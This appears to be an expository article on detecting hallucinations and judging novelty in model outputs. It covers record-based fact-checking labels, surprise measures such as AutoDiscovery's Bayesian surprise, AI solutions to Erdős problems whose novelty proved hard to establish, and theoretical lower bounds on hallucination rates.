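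One subject is the American engineer Vannevar Bush. If Wikipedia gives his birthplace as Everett, Massachusetts, it supports a claim that he was born there and refutes a claim that he was born in Chicago. The evidence is insufficient to judge a claim that he owned a grey cat unless the page mentions his pets.

In a random sample of 1,000 GPT-5-mini articles, Wikipedia had a page on 567 of the subjects. On average, 68.4% of the claims in those articles were labelled supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% insufficient. GPT-5-mini's error rate is therefore 1.2%, or nearly 32% if the claims labelled insufficient also count as errors.

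Saeed and Razniewski favour the lower figure. The links in each article supplied the subjects of later ones, so the project moved from well-known subjects to obscure ones. Between the first and sixth steps away from the starting article, the supported share fell from 94% to 56% and the insufficient share rose from 4% to 43%, while the refuted share never exceeded 2%. They conclude that the model was making more claims that the evidence could not settle, not more false ones. But an invented detail about an obscure subject would also count as insufficient, because few sources cover the subject well enough to contradict it, so the low refuted share is also consistent with the model making more false claims.

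### Two labels or three

However good its search is, a checker with only two labels, supported and not supported, flags every true claim that is missing from the written record and that the judge cannot infer from the documents. For these claims, the new-truth false-alarm rate is 100%, while the familiar rate is only the share of documented truths for which the checker fails to find or recognize support. If the checker has a third label for refuted claims, the user can reject only those and treat other unsupported claims as open.

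Definitions and benchmarks differ on this point. In their 2025 survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman define a hallucination as fluent content that is inaccurate "or unsupported by external evidence", although they note that unsupported additions can be accurate. FActScore, the 2023 method that introduced the extract-retrieve-label procedure, has two labels. VeriScore added the third in 2024, and VeriFastScore dropped it in 2025.

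Some recent evaluations distinguish contradicted claims from unsupported ones but then merge the two. In *EvoTrustRAG* (2026), a judge labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not enough information, but one metric counts an answer as faulty if any of its claims gets either of the latter two labels. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) labels "unverifiable" and "non-factual" claims separately but counts neither as supported. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of scientific peer reviews, counts a reviewer's claim as hallucinated if the paper under review either contradicts it or fails to support it. By contrast, *Tracing the Cascade* (2026), which evaluates scientific agents, and *ElementCheck* (2026), which checks long texts against Google results, have their judges label the two cases separately. The older fact-checking benchmarks FEVER and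 AVeriTeC also label them separately.

Giving unsupported and false claims the same label is sometimes right. If a model's review of a paper describes an experiment that isn't in the paper, the description is wrong, because the paper is the complete record of its own contents. Using the same label causes problems when the detector is meant to judge whether claims about the world are true.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured the downside of grouping unsupported claims with false ones. A person labelled 900 answers by three small models to questions from three standard datasets as factually correct or not. Several other models then judged the same answers under two kinds of instruction. The first treated anything that the short reference answer didn't support as a hallucination, while the second counted only contradictions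 and false details.

The reported counts imply that, with the first instruction, GPT-5.4 flagged 778 of the 900 answers, of which 381 (49%) were correct. With the second, it flagged 430, of which 76 (18%) were correct. Many of the correct answers it flagged included a true detail that was missing from the reference. The wording affected Claude Opus 4.7 much less. Even with the first instruction, it flagged only 442 answers, of which 84 were correct. The references were a few words long, and a web search would support many of the extra details, so the 49% is not an estimate for checkers that search the web.

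### How reliable the third label is

A third label helps only if the checker assigns it correctly. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran a checker on 293 claims with known labels. In the first test, they gave it small collections built from the annotators' own evidence to make the evidence easy to find. The checker still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence settled, although its judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge abstained on 15 of those 33 and reached a definite verdict on the other 18, but a safety rule then overturned those 18 verdicts.

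One claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to their country's prosperity. The checker found the sentence that refutes it, and the judge concluded "refuted" in the written reasoning but entered "supported" in the verdict field. The safety rule changed the verdict to "not enough information" because it found no supporting passage.

When Pavlíček and colleagues switched to the full collections, including 20.8 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by a further 17 to 29 percentage points. A "no evidence found" label can therefore mean that the search missed the evidence or that the judge mishandled it, so the label is a weak sign that a claim is new. Systems in a recent AVeriTeC competition also did poorly on missing and conflicting evidence, with none scoring above 0.1 on those classes.

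Benchmark design may be part of the problem. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) points out that some "not enough information" examples pair a claim with a placeholder or an unrelated passage, so a model can learn to spot the mismatch instead of assessing the evidence. Harder examples pair the claim with relevant but incomplete passages, and a model may treat the overlap as support. A claimed discovery usually resembles the harder examples, because much has been published on the same subject. A checker could therefore accept a false discovery as well as flag a true one.

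Even a perfect judge with three labels can reject a true claim if it contradicts the record. In 1980, medical textbooks attributed stomach ulcers mainly to acid and stress. A checker that relied on those books could well have returned "refuted" for the claim that a bacterium causes many ulcers. The third label protects only new claims that the record doesn't address.

### The Scientist QA study

Access to the right documents can make errors much easier to detect. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues built Scientist QA, a set of 2,925 questions that each ask a model to choose between two similar scientists. They picked the most similar pairs from profiles of 9,090 scientists who have Wikipedia pages. For each pair, Google's Gemini wrote a description that fits both scientists and added one fact that rules out one of them. One question describes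 a prominent theoretical physicist and Foreign Member of the Royal Society who never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten.

Hu and colleagues tested four families of models, each at two levels of reasoning. When the models saw only the two names, they got between 2.5% and 37.2% of the questions wrong. When they also saw both profiles, they made no errors in six of the eight settings and got 3.4% wrong in the worst.

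Many of the names-only errors occurred even though the model could recall the relevant facts. The researchers also asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist (for example, whether Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics). With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both questions correctly in 61% of the cases where it chose the wrong scientist.

The researchers then tested how well detectors could find the errors of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the full set, six detectors without outside evidence had low AUROCs, from 0.528 (semantic entropy) to 0.657 (a trained probe), partly because the model was often confident in its errors. MiniCheck, which scores whether a document supports a statement, was given both scientists' full profiles. One version reached 0.809, and a contrastive version, which compares the two candidates, reached 0.987.

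The gap between 0.657 and 0.987 mostly reflects how much the profiles help, as they did when the models themselves could read them. MiniCheck had the profiles, while the other detectors had only the model's outputs or internal activations. Hu and colleagues rightly warn against treating these figures as a contest between two methods. The questions also came from the profiles, so the profiles were sure to contain the information needed to answer them. A checker that searches the web may not find that information, and it seldom has just two candidates to compare.

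There is no equivalent of a complete profile for an undiscovered fact, because no document contains the fact yet. The 0.987 figure therefore doesn't indicate how well a record check would judge discoveries.

### One unpublished result, two kinds of detector

The bound that at least 67.2% of the zeta zeros lie on the critical line shows how the two classes of detector treat a correct result before anyone publishes it. Suppose, using made-up sample figures, that a detector of the first class prompts the model ten times for the best lower bound it can give.

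Before the model has a proof, nine of ten samples might give the published figure of 41.6% and one the correct new figure of 67.2%. An agreement score flags the new figure because it appears in only one sample. Once the proof is in the model's working text, all ten samples give 67.2% and the claim passes. A persuasive but faulty proof could have the same effect.

A record check extracts the claim and retrieves papers on the zeros, including the one that proves the "at least 41.6%" bound. None contains the new figure, "at least 67.2%". The two bounds are compatible, so the right label is "no evidence found", though a careless judge might choose "refuted" because the numbers differ.

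| | Agreement among samples | Record check with two labels | Record check with three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No proof yet** | Flagged | Flagged | No evidence found |
| **Proof found but unpublished** | Passes | Flagged | No evidence found |
| **Proof published** | Passes | Passes | Supported |

Although the claim is true throughout, the agreement score changes when the model finds the proof, and the result of the record check changes when someone publishes it. Saeed and Razniewski note that their own verdicts can change too, because a claim that nobody can verify today may become verifiable later.

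Someone could add the model's proof to the document collection before publication. The detector would then count the claim as supported, but it would do the same for a false claim with a faulty proof. A verifier such as Lean is the right tool for checking whether a proof is valid.

*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2026) combines several scores based on a model's own samples and keeps the false-alarm rate below a level that the user chooses. It sets the thresholds with questions that the model answers correctly according to a reference answer, so the guarantee applies only to similar questions.

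### When missing evidence counts against a claim

Defenders of record checks can reply that most unsupported claims that models make in ordinary use are false. People mostly ask about well-documented things, and if a model cites a court case that no database contains, it has very probably invented the case. Flagging unsupported claims would then catch many errors and very few discoveries.

The strength of this defence depends on how complete the record is. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone asking whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The answer is no if a complete index of the conference's papers has no such title, but it remains unknown if only the top twenty search results have been checked and none match. Scientist QA depends on the same condition, because the absence of a Nobel Prize from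 a list of Witten's awards shows that he never received one only if the list is complete.

Models often treat a partial record as if it were complete. Min and colleagues gave three models records that lacked the item in question. When a record did not cover the whole question, the models answered "no" in 37% to 76% of cases. Explaining the rule reduced this to 13% to 45%. When the wording only implied that a record was partial, the models recognized this at most 28% of the time. The pages that a fact-checker retrieves are usually partial too, so a model acting as judge may treat a failed search as a refutation.

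Even a perfect index would not be enough to verify a discovery. A complete archive of mathematics papers, for example, could show that a theorem is new, but not whether it is true.

A lack of written support can be evidence against a claim about a familiar subject without being evidence against a new claim about an open problem. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims about familiar subjects, of which 800 are true, and a checker finds support for 95% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. It finds no support for 40 true claims and 190 false ones, so 83% of the unsupported claims are false, compared with 20% of all the claims. Now suppose the model makes 1,000 new claims about open problems, of which 200 are true, and the checker finds support for none of the 1,000. Of these unsupported claims, 80% are false, but 80% were false before the check too, so the check adds no information.

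## How far models and people are surprised by the same claims

A literature search can show that a claim is unpublished, but not whether people would have expected it to be false. This matters to researchers who use models to look for discoveries, because a surprising result is usually worth more than one that everybody expected. Asking people about thousands of candidate claims would take too long, so some systems measure the model's surprise instead. This works only if models and people tend to be surprised by the same things.

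### Bayesian surprise

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proposes hypotheses about a dataset without being given a research question, then writes and runs code to test each one. It uses a form of tree search to choose which hypotheses to follow up, based on how far the test results change the model's answers.

"Belief" here means only how often the model answers "true". The calculation has four steps.

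1. Show the model the hypothesis alone and ask *n* times whether it is true. Let *k* be the number of "true" answers. With GPT-4o, the main model in the study, *n* was 30.
2. Run the test, add the results to the prompt, and ask *n* more times. Let *m* be the number of "true" answers this time.
3. Turn the counts into two Beta distributions, Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*) for before the test and Beta(1 + *k* + *m*, 1 + 2*n* − *k* − *m*) for after it. A Beta distribution is a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, here the possible probabilities that the data support the hypothesis. Beta(*a*, *b*) has mean *a*/(*a* + *b*) and gets narrower as *a* and *b* grow.
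4. Compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the curves, *D* = ∫ *q*(θ) ln[*q*(θ)/*p*(θ)] dθ, where *p* is the curve before the test and *q* the curve after it. *D* is zero when the curves are identical and grows as they move apart.

This divergence is the Bayesian surprise. AutoDiscovery counts it only if the mean crosses one half, which means the model has switched between rating the hypothesis likely true and likely false. Otherwise the score is zero.

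One of the system's regressions used records from 80 brain donors to test whether education changes how strongly Alzheimer's damage lowers scores on a test of mental function. It found no sign of such an effect (*p* = 0.98). Suppose, with made-up counts, that the model answered "true" 8 times out of 10 before this result and once out of 10 after it. The table compares that case with two others.

| "True" before | "True" after | Mean before | Mean after | Divergence | Score |
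|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 2.43 | 2.43 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 4.71 | 0 |
| 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The second row scores zero, even though the model's answers changed more than in the first row, because the mean stayed above one half. For a hypothesis that the model first favoured, the mean reaches one half only if *k* + *m* is at most *n*. So a model that answered "true" every time at first must answer "false" every time afterwards to register any surprise. If its first answers were evenly split, almost any change registers as surprise. The search treated all scores above zero alike, so the third row would have earned as much reward as the first.

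The oddity arises because step 3 pools the answers from before and after the test. Agarwal and colleagues pool them because the new answers alone don't reflect the model's earlier view. For the hypothesis that health strongly predicts lifespan, GPT-4o started at 0.96. After it was given 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its new answers averaged 0.51, as if it had started with no opinion. Pooling gave 0.74, which keeps some of the original confidence.

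In February 2026, the team replaced the divergence with the change in the mean and made the reward continuous. By the new measure, the second row (a change of 0.37) ranks above the first (0.30). The human study used the original version.

### People rate the hypotheses

For that study, the team recruited people online who had a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject. The paper reports 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets, with three raters for each. That figure may be the number of ratings, because the introduction mentions only "500+ hypotheses", and 540 hypotheses with three raters each would give 1,620 ratings.

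The hypotheses came from four versions of the search, each guided by a different signal. Three of the signals were the model's direct answers to questions about a hypothesis.

| What guided the search | Share that surprised people |
|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% |
| The model's answer on whether the hypothesis was useful | 21% |
| The model's answer on whether it was interesting | 15% |
| The model's answer on whether it was surprising | 11% |

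The 95% confidence interval for the top figure runs from 63% to 71%, so sampling error can't explain the gap. Comparing the model's answers before and after the evidence works far better than asking it whether it is surprised. Surprise also seems to be separate from interest. People gave all four sets of hypotheses nearly the same average ratings for interest (0.73 to 0.76) and usefulness (0.78 to 0.80).

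The 67% is based on how far people believed each hypothesis, not on whether they said they were surprised. They gave their belief on a slider from 0 (false) through 0.5 (unsure) to 1 (true). A result presumably counted as surprising when it fell on the other side of the midpoint from the rater's belief. If so, guessing would produce about 50%, and 67% means that the raters shared many of the model's wrong expectations. But this rule would also count a rater with no real opinion as surprised if they left the slider at 0.45 and the result supported the hypothesis.

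Some of the raters, whom the paper calls domain experts, described themselves as unfamiliar with the dataset and its field, and the median rater spent 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses. The figure was 64% for raters with low familiarity, 66% for medium and 62% for high, so familiarity made little difference. The overall figure of 67% is higher than all three, which an ordinary average of them can't be, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

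A surprising test result may also be wrong. In most of the surprising cases, the model had expected support for a hypothesis, but the test found none. A test on 80 donors can easily miss a real effect. In the team's own checks, about 98% of the sampled experiments were valid and correctly coded, but those checks didn't test whether the findings would hold in new data.

### Claims that surprise people but not the model

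According to Agarwal and colleagues, every hypothesis in the pool had surprised the model, so the study shows how often people are surprised by claims that surprised the model, not the reverse. For instance, many people are surprised that in a group of 23, two people probably share a birthday. A model that has read about this puzzle many times will answer "true" before and after any test, so its Bayesian surprise is zero and raters never see the claim.

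This gap matters because the 67% is a precision, and the missing figure is a recall. Suppose a system tests 1,000 hypotheses, 200 of them surprise the model, and 134 of those also surprise people. If only 80 of the other 800 would surprise people, the model is surprised by 134 of the 214 claims that surprise people, or 63%. If 536 of the 800 would, it is surprised by 134 of 670, or 20%. In the second case, people are surprised 67% of the time whether or not the model is, so the model's surprise carries no information about theirs. The study's data are consistent with both cases.

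The low figures for the other three searches are weak evidence that few hypotheses surprise people in general, which would favour the first case. But if the pool contained only hypotheses that surprised the model, those figures don't cover the rest either. Having people rate a random sample of hypotheses that did not surprise the model would settle the question.

### Findings that earlier findings gave away

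People stop being surprised by things they have already learned. At first, the model in AutoDiscovery could keep being surprised by similar findings, because AutoDiscovery asked it about each hypothesis without mentioning earlier results. For example, if one test showed that income predicts savings in a dataset, a later test of the same link among older people could surprise the model again.

In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) measured how often earlier findings change experts' beliefs about a hypothesis. They gave experts in neuroscience and social science 50 hypotheses per field, each with the results of the five most similar earlier tests. The experts changed their beliefs in about half the cases. Among the hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had counted as surprising, the experts judged earlier findings informative for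 13 of 44 in neuroscience (29.5%) and 8 of 32 in social science (25%).

These are small numbers, and the appendix that should describe the expert study contains only "TBA". The paper's introduction also makes a stronger claim, that earlier discoveries "substantially implied" these findings. An earlier result can be informative about a later one without implying it, so the share of redundant findings may be lower.

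The team repeated the comparison with a model, GPT-5-mini. They gave it the 25 most similar earlier results before asking for its first belief, and counted a surprise whenever its average answer then changed by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. In runs of 200 hypotheses, the added context reduced the number of surprises from about 85 to 53, a net drop of 37%. It removed 53.5% of the original surprises but created new ones equal to 16% of the original number, apparently because some earlier results were misleading.

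How much a claim surprises a model therefore depends on what the prompt contains, even when the model's weights are fixed. People's surprise also depends on the background they are given, so a fair comparison would give both the same background.

### Surprising words

Research on metaphors compares models and people on many more examples, although it concerns wording rather than facts. It uses a different measure, surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it. Surprisal doesn't require a test or a change of belief. The simplest token-probability detectors average nearly the same quantity over an answer.

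In *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments*, Momen, Sitter and colleagues (2026) used existing ratings of 15,155 metaphorical words in ordinary English texts. Raters had repeatedly chosen the most novel and the most conventional of four metaphors, which gave each word a novelty score from −1 to 1. In the sentence "The arrested water shone and danced", "danced" scored 0.52 and "arrested" 0.42. Surprisal from 16 models correlated moderately with such scores. The correlation was 0.42 for the smallest version of GPT-2, for example, and 0.36 for the largest.

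A simpler explanation is that people find rare words novel and models find them improbable. Momen and Zarrieß (2026) tested this in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, using eight sizes of the Pythia model, all trained on the same text.

| Predictor of human novelty ratings | Rank correlation | AUROC for picking out novel metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity of the word in general English | 0.66 | 0.90 |
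| Rarity of the word in Pythia's training text | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Surprisal, smallest Pythia (70 million parameters) | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Surprisal, largest Pythia (12 billion parameters) | 0.31 | 0.75 |

A word's rarity doesn't depend on the sentence it appears in, but it predicts the human ratings better than any model's surprisal does. Surprisal's highest correlation with the ratings was 0.62, which the smallest model reached early in training, after 128 steps. At that point its surprisal was almost a measure of rarity, since its correlation with word frequency in the training text was 0.95. As the model learned more about context, its surprisal became less like the human ratings.

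The link also weakens as models grow, though Momen and colleagues found that it strengthened on two sets of artificial sentences. Those sets use each word equally often in conventional and novel metaphors, so only context, not word frequency, can distinguish them. This fits the rarity explanation, because larger models are better at using context. In natural text, where rarity and novelty go together, a model that predicts text more accurately can be less accurate at predicting what people find new.

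None of these models is close to the best of late 2026, and nobody in these studies rated factual claims. The results are still evidence against treating a low token probability as a sign that people would find the content new. Much of the apparent agreement between models and people may come from rare words.

### Problems that only looked open

Judgments of whether a claim is surprising or new depend on who makes them. Thomas Bloom's website ErdosProblems.com collects more than a thousand problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in papers over several decades, and marks each as open or solved. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" there roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched online for a solution and failed to find one. They had GPT-5 search again, and it found published solutions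 to ten of the problems marked open. One solution was in a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and the standard review of that paper did not mention it.

In another case from the same collection, two specialists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, had wondered for years how many parity checks a certain kind of error-correcting code needs, given a graph with *n* points. GPT-5 first put the number firmly at about *n* and cited an online answer that didn't exist. When they objected, it gave a correct proof that the code needs at least *n*/2 checks, rounded down. They then found a construction showing that this number is enough.

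Soon afterwards they learned that Alon had published the same answer nearly three years earlier, with the same proof of the lower bound. The result was new to the two people who had posed the question, but probably not to GPT-5, which seems to have reproduced Alon's proof without naming the source. GPT-5 Pro did name the source in response to a fresh query.

### The study of 700 problems

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) checked for novelty on a larger scale in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025, they gave all 700 Erdős problems then marked open to Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, and had mathematicians grade the answers that passed the agent's own verifier.

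| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that the agent's verifier passed | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the problem that Erdős intended | 13 |
| Of those 13, answers with no known earlier solution | 5 |

Fifty of the 63 correct answers relied on a flawed or misread problem statement and had no mathematical value. Of the other 13, eight were to problems that already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia found the published solution itself in five of those cases. In the other three, it worked out an answer and people later found an earlier one. The last five answers appeared to be new, but three of them settled only part of a problem.

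The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains why 13 out of 700 is not a success rate. The 13 include both proofs and solutions found in existing literature, and nobody has established that all 700 problems were open to begin with.

Feng and colleagues found it harder to establish that the answers were new than that they were correct. The count of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five as the team and outside experts found earlier work, and the researchers call their classification an upper bound on novelty. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Aletheia solved four open problems on its own in the study.

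Problem 397 shows how far apart the two checks can be. It asks whether only finitely many products of central binomial coefficients are equal to each other, where the *m*-th coefficient, *C*(*m*), is the number of ways to choose *m* things from 2*m*. Aletheia found an infinite family of equal products. One member is

*C*(3) × *C*(4) × *C*(50) = *C*(2) × *C*(6) × *C*(49).

Anyone can check the answer by confirming that *C*(50) is 3.96 times *C*(49) and that 20 × 70 × 3.96 equals 6 × 924. People took much longer to notice that essentially the same question had appeared in a 2012 test for teenagers competing to join China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. Someone on a forum about the test had called the problem "too easy", but the answer was new to the people who kept the list of open problems.

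Even the person who asks a question may already have the answer. The solution to Problem 333 follows from a theorem that Erdős published with Donald Newman in 1977, before he posed the problem. People on social media briefly celebrated an AI solution before the Aletheia team pointed to the older paper. A counterexample for Problem 707 appeared in a 1947 paper, decades before Erdős posed that problem. *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025) invites readers to look for other problems that were solved before they were posed.

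In some cases the model's training text may have contained an answer that the experts didn't know. A remark in a 1981 paper settles Problem 1089, though its authors seem not to have realized this. Aletheia never mentions that paper in its logs, but it cites the sequel many times. Feng and colleagues suspect "subconscious plagiarism", meaning that the model reproduced something from its training text without attribution, but they can't tell from the logs whether it recalled the answer or derived it.

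Novelty also comes in degrees. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) presents a solution to the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully solved by AI without human help. The result was new, but its strategy closely resembles earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance. Pomerance then extended his own methods to reach similar results.

### What wrong labels do to a detector's score

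There are other cases like these. *From Solvers to Research* reproduces counts from a public list of AI results on Erdős problems. The list's editors had found no comparable literature for 57 to 61 results, depending on the count, and for another 24 or 25 they found some only after the AI had produced its result. So about three in ten of the results that at first had no known precedent turned out to have one. Similarly, *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, dropped a problem on a second review because its answer was already in the literature.

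The Aletheia study is a year old, and Feng and colleagues think the right expert could easily have solved any of the problems settled in it. Results such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis are much harder, and people are far less likely to have overlooked an earlier proof of a problem that famous. Forgotten solutions are mainly a risk for obscure questions, which are also the easiest to collect in large numbers for a test.

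Anyone measuring how often a detector flags new truths needs claims that really are new. Suppose a detector flags 20% of familiar truths and 60% of new ones. A researcher tests it on 1,300 correct answers to "open" problems, but 800 of the answers are already in the literature, the same proportion as in the Aletheia study. The detector flags 300 of the 500 new answers and 160 of the 800 old ones, so the researcher reports a rate of 35% for new truths. This makes the gap between new and familiar truths appear to be 15 percentage points instead of 40. The error would be smaller if detectors flag forgotten results more often than well-known ones, which they might, since a model has seen few texts that mention forgotten results.

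## Rare facts: why models make them up, and when rare means new

Forgotten theorems are rare in a model's training text, and models tend to make more mistakes about rare things. For one kind of fact, researchers have proved that certain models make things up at a minimum rate, which depends on how many facts appear only once in the training text. The proofs cover only facts that nothing else in the text helps to predict, so they don't show that a model must guess at everything the text lacks, including every discovery.

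### Facts that no pattern predicts

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts arbitrary. One of their examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A model trained on a million other people's lunches still can't work out what she ate. Birthdays are also arbitrary. By contrast, 572 < 120,523 is a systematic fact. A model that has learned to compare numbers can get it right even if the inequality never appeared in its training text, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to get systematic facts wrong.

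Many facts are partly predictable. If Wilkins has the same lunch in the same place every day, a model that has learned the pattern can predict next Tuesday's lunch, and it will make up answers about his lunches less often.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

Alan Turing found a way to estimate a sample's missing mass, which is the probability that the next mention from the same source will be of a fact not yet in the sample. I. J. Good published the method in 1953. The estimate is the number of facts that occur exactly once in the sample, called singletons or monofacts, divided by the total number of mentions.

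Suppose a text contains 10,000 mentions of birthdays, and 2,000 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. The estimated chance that the next mention will be new is 2,000 out of 10,000, or 20%. This is because if you removed any one of those 2,000 mentions, the other 9,999 wouldn't include the same fact. So 20% of the mentions would have been new to someone who had read all the others, and the 10,001st should be new about as often.

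The estimate gets more accurate as the sample grows. A guarantee in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) implies that, with 99% probability, the estimate is within 6 percentage points of the true figure for a sample of 10,000 mentions and within 0.6 points for a million.

The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. If 500 famous people account for the other 8,000 mentions, the text covers 2,500 people and 80% of them are singletons, but the missing mass is still about 20%. This figure refers to facts outside the text, so it would not change if a model memorized all 2,000 singletons. The singletons matter because their number indicates how much the text leaves out.

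### The bound for calibrated models

Kalai and Vempala used this estimate to prove a lower limit on how often a model generates false "factoids". A factoid is a plausible piece of information that may be true or false. They make four assumptions:

- The training text consists of independent samples from a source that doesn't change, with at most one factoid per document.
- Every factoid in the training text is true.
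- False factoids greatly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training text, all the factoids it lacks are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in the source. Kalai and Vempala call this regularity.

The limit is useful only for models that are close to calibrated. Calibration here compares a model's probabilities with how often people write something, not with how often the model's answers are right. For example, all the factoids that a calibrated model generates with a probability of one in a million each must also have an average frequency of one in a million in the source.

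With a probability of at least 1 − *d*,

hallucination rate ≥ *S* − *C* − 3*r*/*d* − √(6 ln(6/*d*)/*n*).

Here *S* is the singleton rate, *C* is the model's miscalibration (zero for a perfectly calibrated model), *r* is the ratio of true factoids to false ones, and *n* is the number of documents.

The proof starts from calibration. If 20% of the source's mentions are of facts missing from the training text, a calibrated model must give about 20% of its probability to factoids that the text lacks. Nearly all of these factoids are false, and by regularity nothing distinguishes the true ones from the false ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

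The limit can't be much higher than this. Kalai and Vempala describe a procedure that divides 20% of the probability evenly among the missing factoids and 80% evenly among those in the text. The resulting model is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at most 20% of the time.

The limit depends heavily on regularity. If the missing factoids are equally likely to be true but can differ in expected frequency, the term 3*r*/*d* becomes *n* times as large. With a million false factoids for each true one, 10,000 documents and 99% confidence, the term is then 3, which makes the limit useless because no rate can exceed 1. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version always becomes useless once the training text is large enough, and derives other lower limits to complement it.

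### Questions and "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to cover question answering, which is how people mostly use models, and to allow for a model declining to answer. The work led to a *Nature* article by the same four researchers, which Georgia Tech announced in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*.

In their setup, each question has one right answer, picked at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other question. A training example gives either the right answer or "I don't know". A singleton is now a question that the *N* training examples answer exactly once. With 99% probability,

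error rate ≥ *S* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *G*.

*E* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which for birthdays is 364. *G* is a calibration gap, the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of the source made up of answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/*E*. Ordinary training tends to keep *G* small, because if there were a gap, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions.

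The proof uses a second task, classifying answers as valid or wrong when half the examples are valid. Any model that generates answers can also do this task by accepting those to which it assigns a probability above a threshold. Apart from the small terms in the formula, its error rate when generating is at least twice its error rate when classifying. If the training text lacks someone's birthday, nothing the model has learned depends on the date, so on average it classifies dates for that person no better than a coin toss. When 20% of questions are about such people, the classification error is at least about 10% and the generation error at least about 20%.

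The table compares the two limits, both at 99% confidence, for a perfectly calibrated model with a singleton rate of 20%. The 2024 column assumes a million false factoids for each true one.

| Training examples | 2024 limit | 2025 limit, for birthdays |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13.8% | None (the formula gives a negative number) |
| 1 million | 19.4% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 19.9% | 18.0% |

The newer theorem guarantees nothing unless the training text is large, but it works for birthdays. The older one fails there because each right date has only 364 wrong ones, which makes the third term of its formula 0.82, far more than the singleton rate of 0.20.

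Suppose people ask a calibrated model that never abstains 1,000 questions about birthdays, in the same proportions as the source mentions them. About 200 will concern people whose birthdays are not in the training text. The model will give a date for all 200, and on average about 0.5 of those dates will be right.

A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" more often than its training text does, but it will then be miscalibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers only the questions it can handle with a database of answers and a calculator, and declines the rest. They regard hallucination as inevitable only for base models, which have had just the first stage of training, but they argue that tests that give no credit for "I don't know" encourage later models to guess.

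Errors of this kind are the easiest for uncertainty detectors to catch. If a model guesses evenly among 365 dates, ten samples will all differ 88% of the time, in which case semantic entropy is at its maximum of 2.30. Real models guess less evenly, but their answers still vary. When asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though the correct date is in autumn. It is much less clear from the theorems why a model would give the same wrong answer every time.

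### Repeating facts on purpose

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how singletons, calibration and hallucination are related. They first used bigram models, simple language models that choose each item using only the one before it. Each training statement listed an actor, a co-star, and a film with its director, genre and year. They set the singleton rate by changing how often statements were repeated.

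As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows a hallucination rate below the singleton rate if the model is miscalibrated, and miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied a lot between models and datasets, so they treat the bound as a guide to the direction of the effects, not a formula for predicting them.

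They then deliberately made models miscalibrated by giving some training statements extra weight. In some cases, adding one extra count for 312 statements, about 6% of the training set, halved the hallucination rate without changing the singleton rate. They attribute this to the model moving probability toward statements it has already learned and away from uncertain ones, which include most hallucinations.

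The second set of experiments used four older neural models, trained further on 10,000 invented biographies. When the singleton rate was about 28%, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training reduced hallucinations by roughly 40% in the T5-Small model. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, but would have kept improving slowly under ordinary training.

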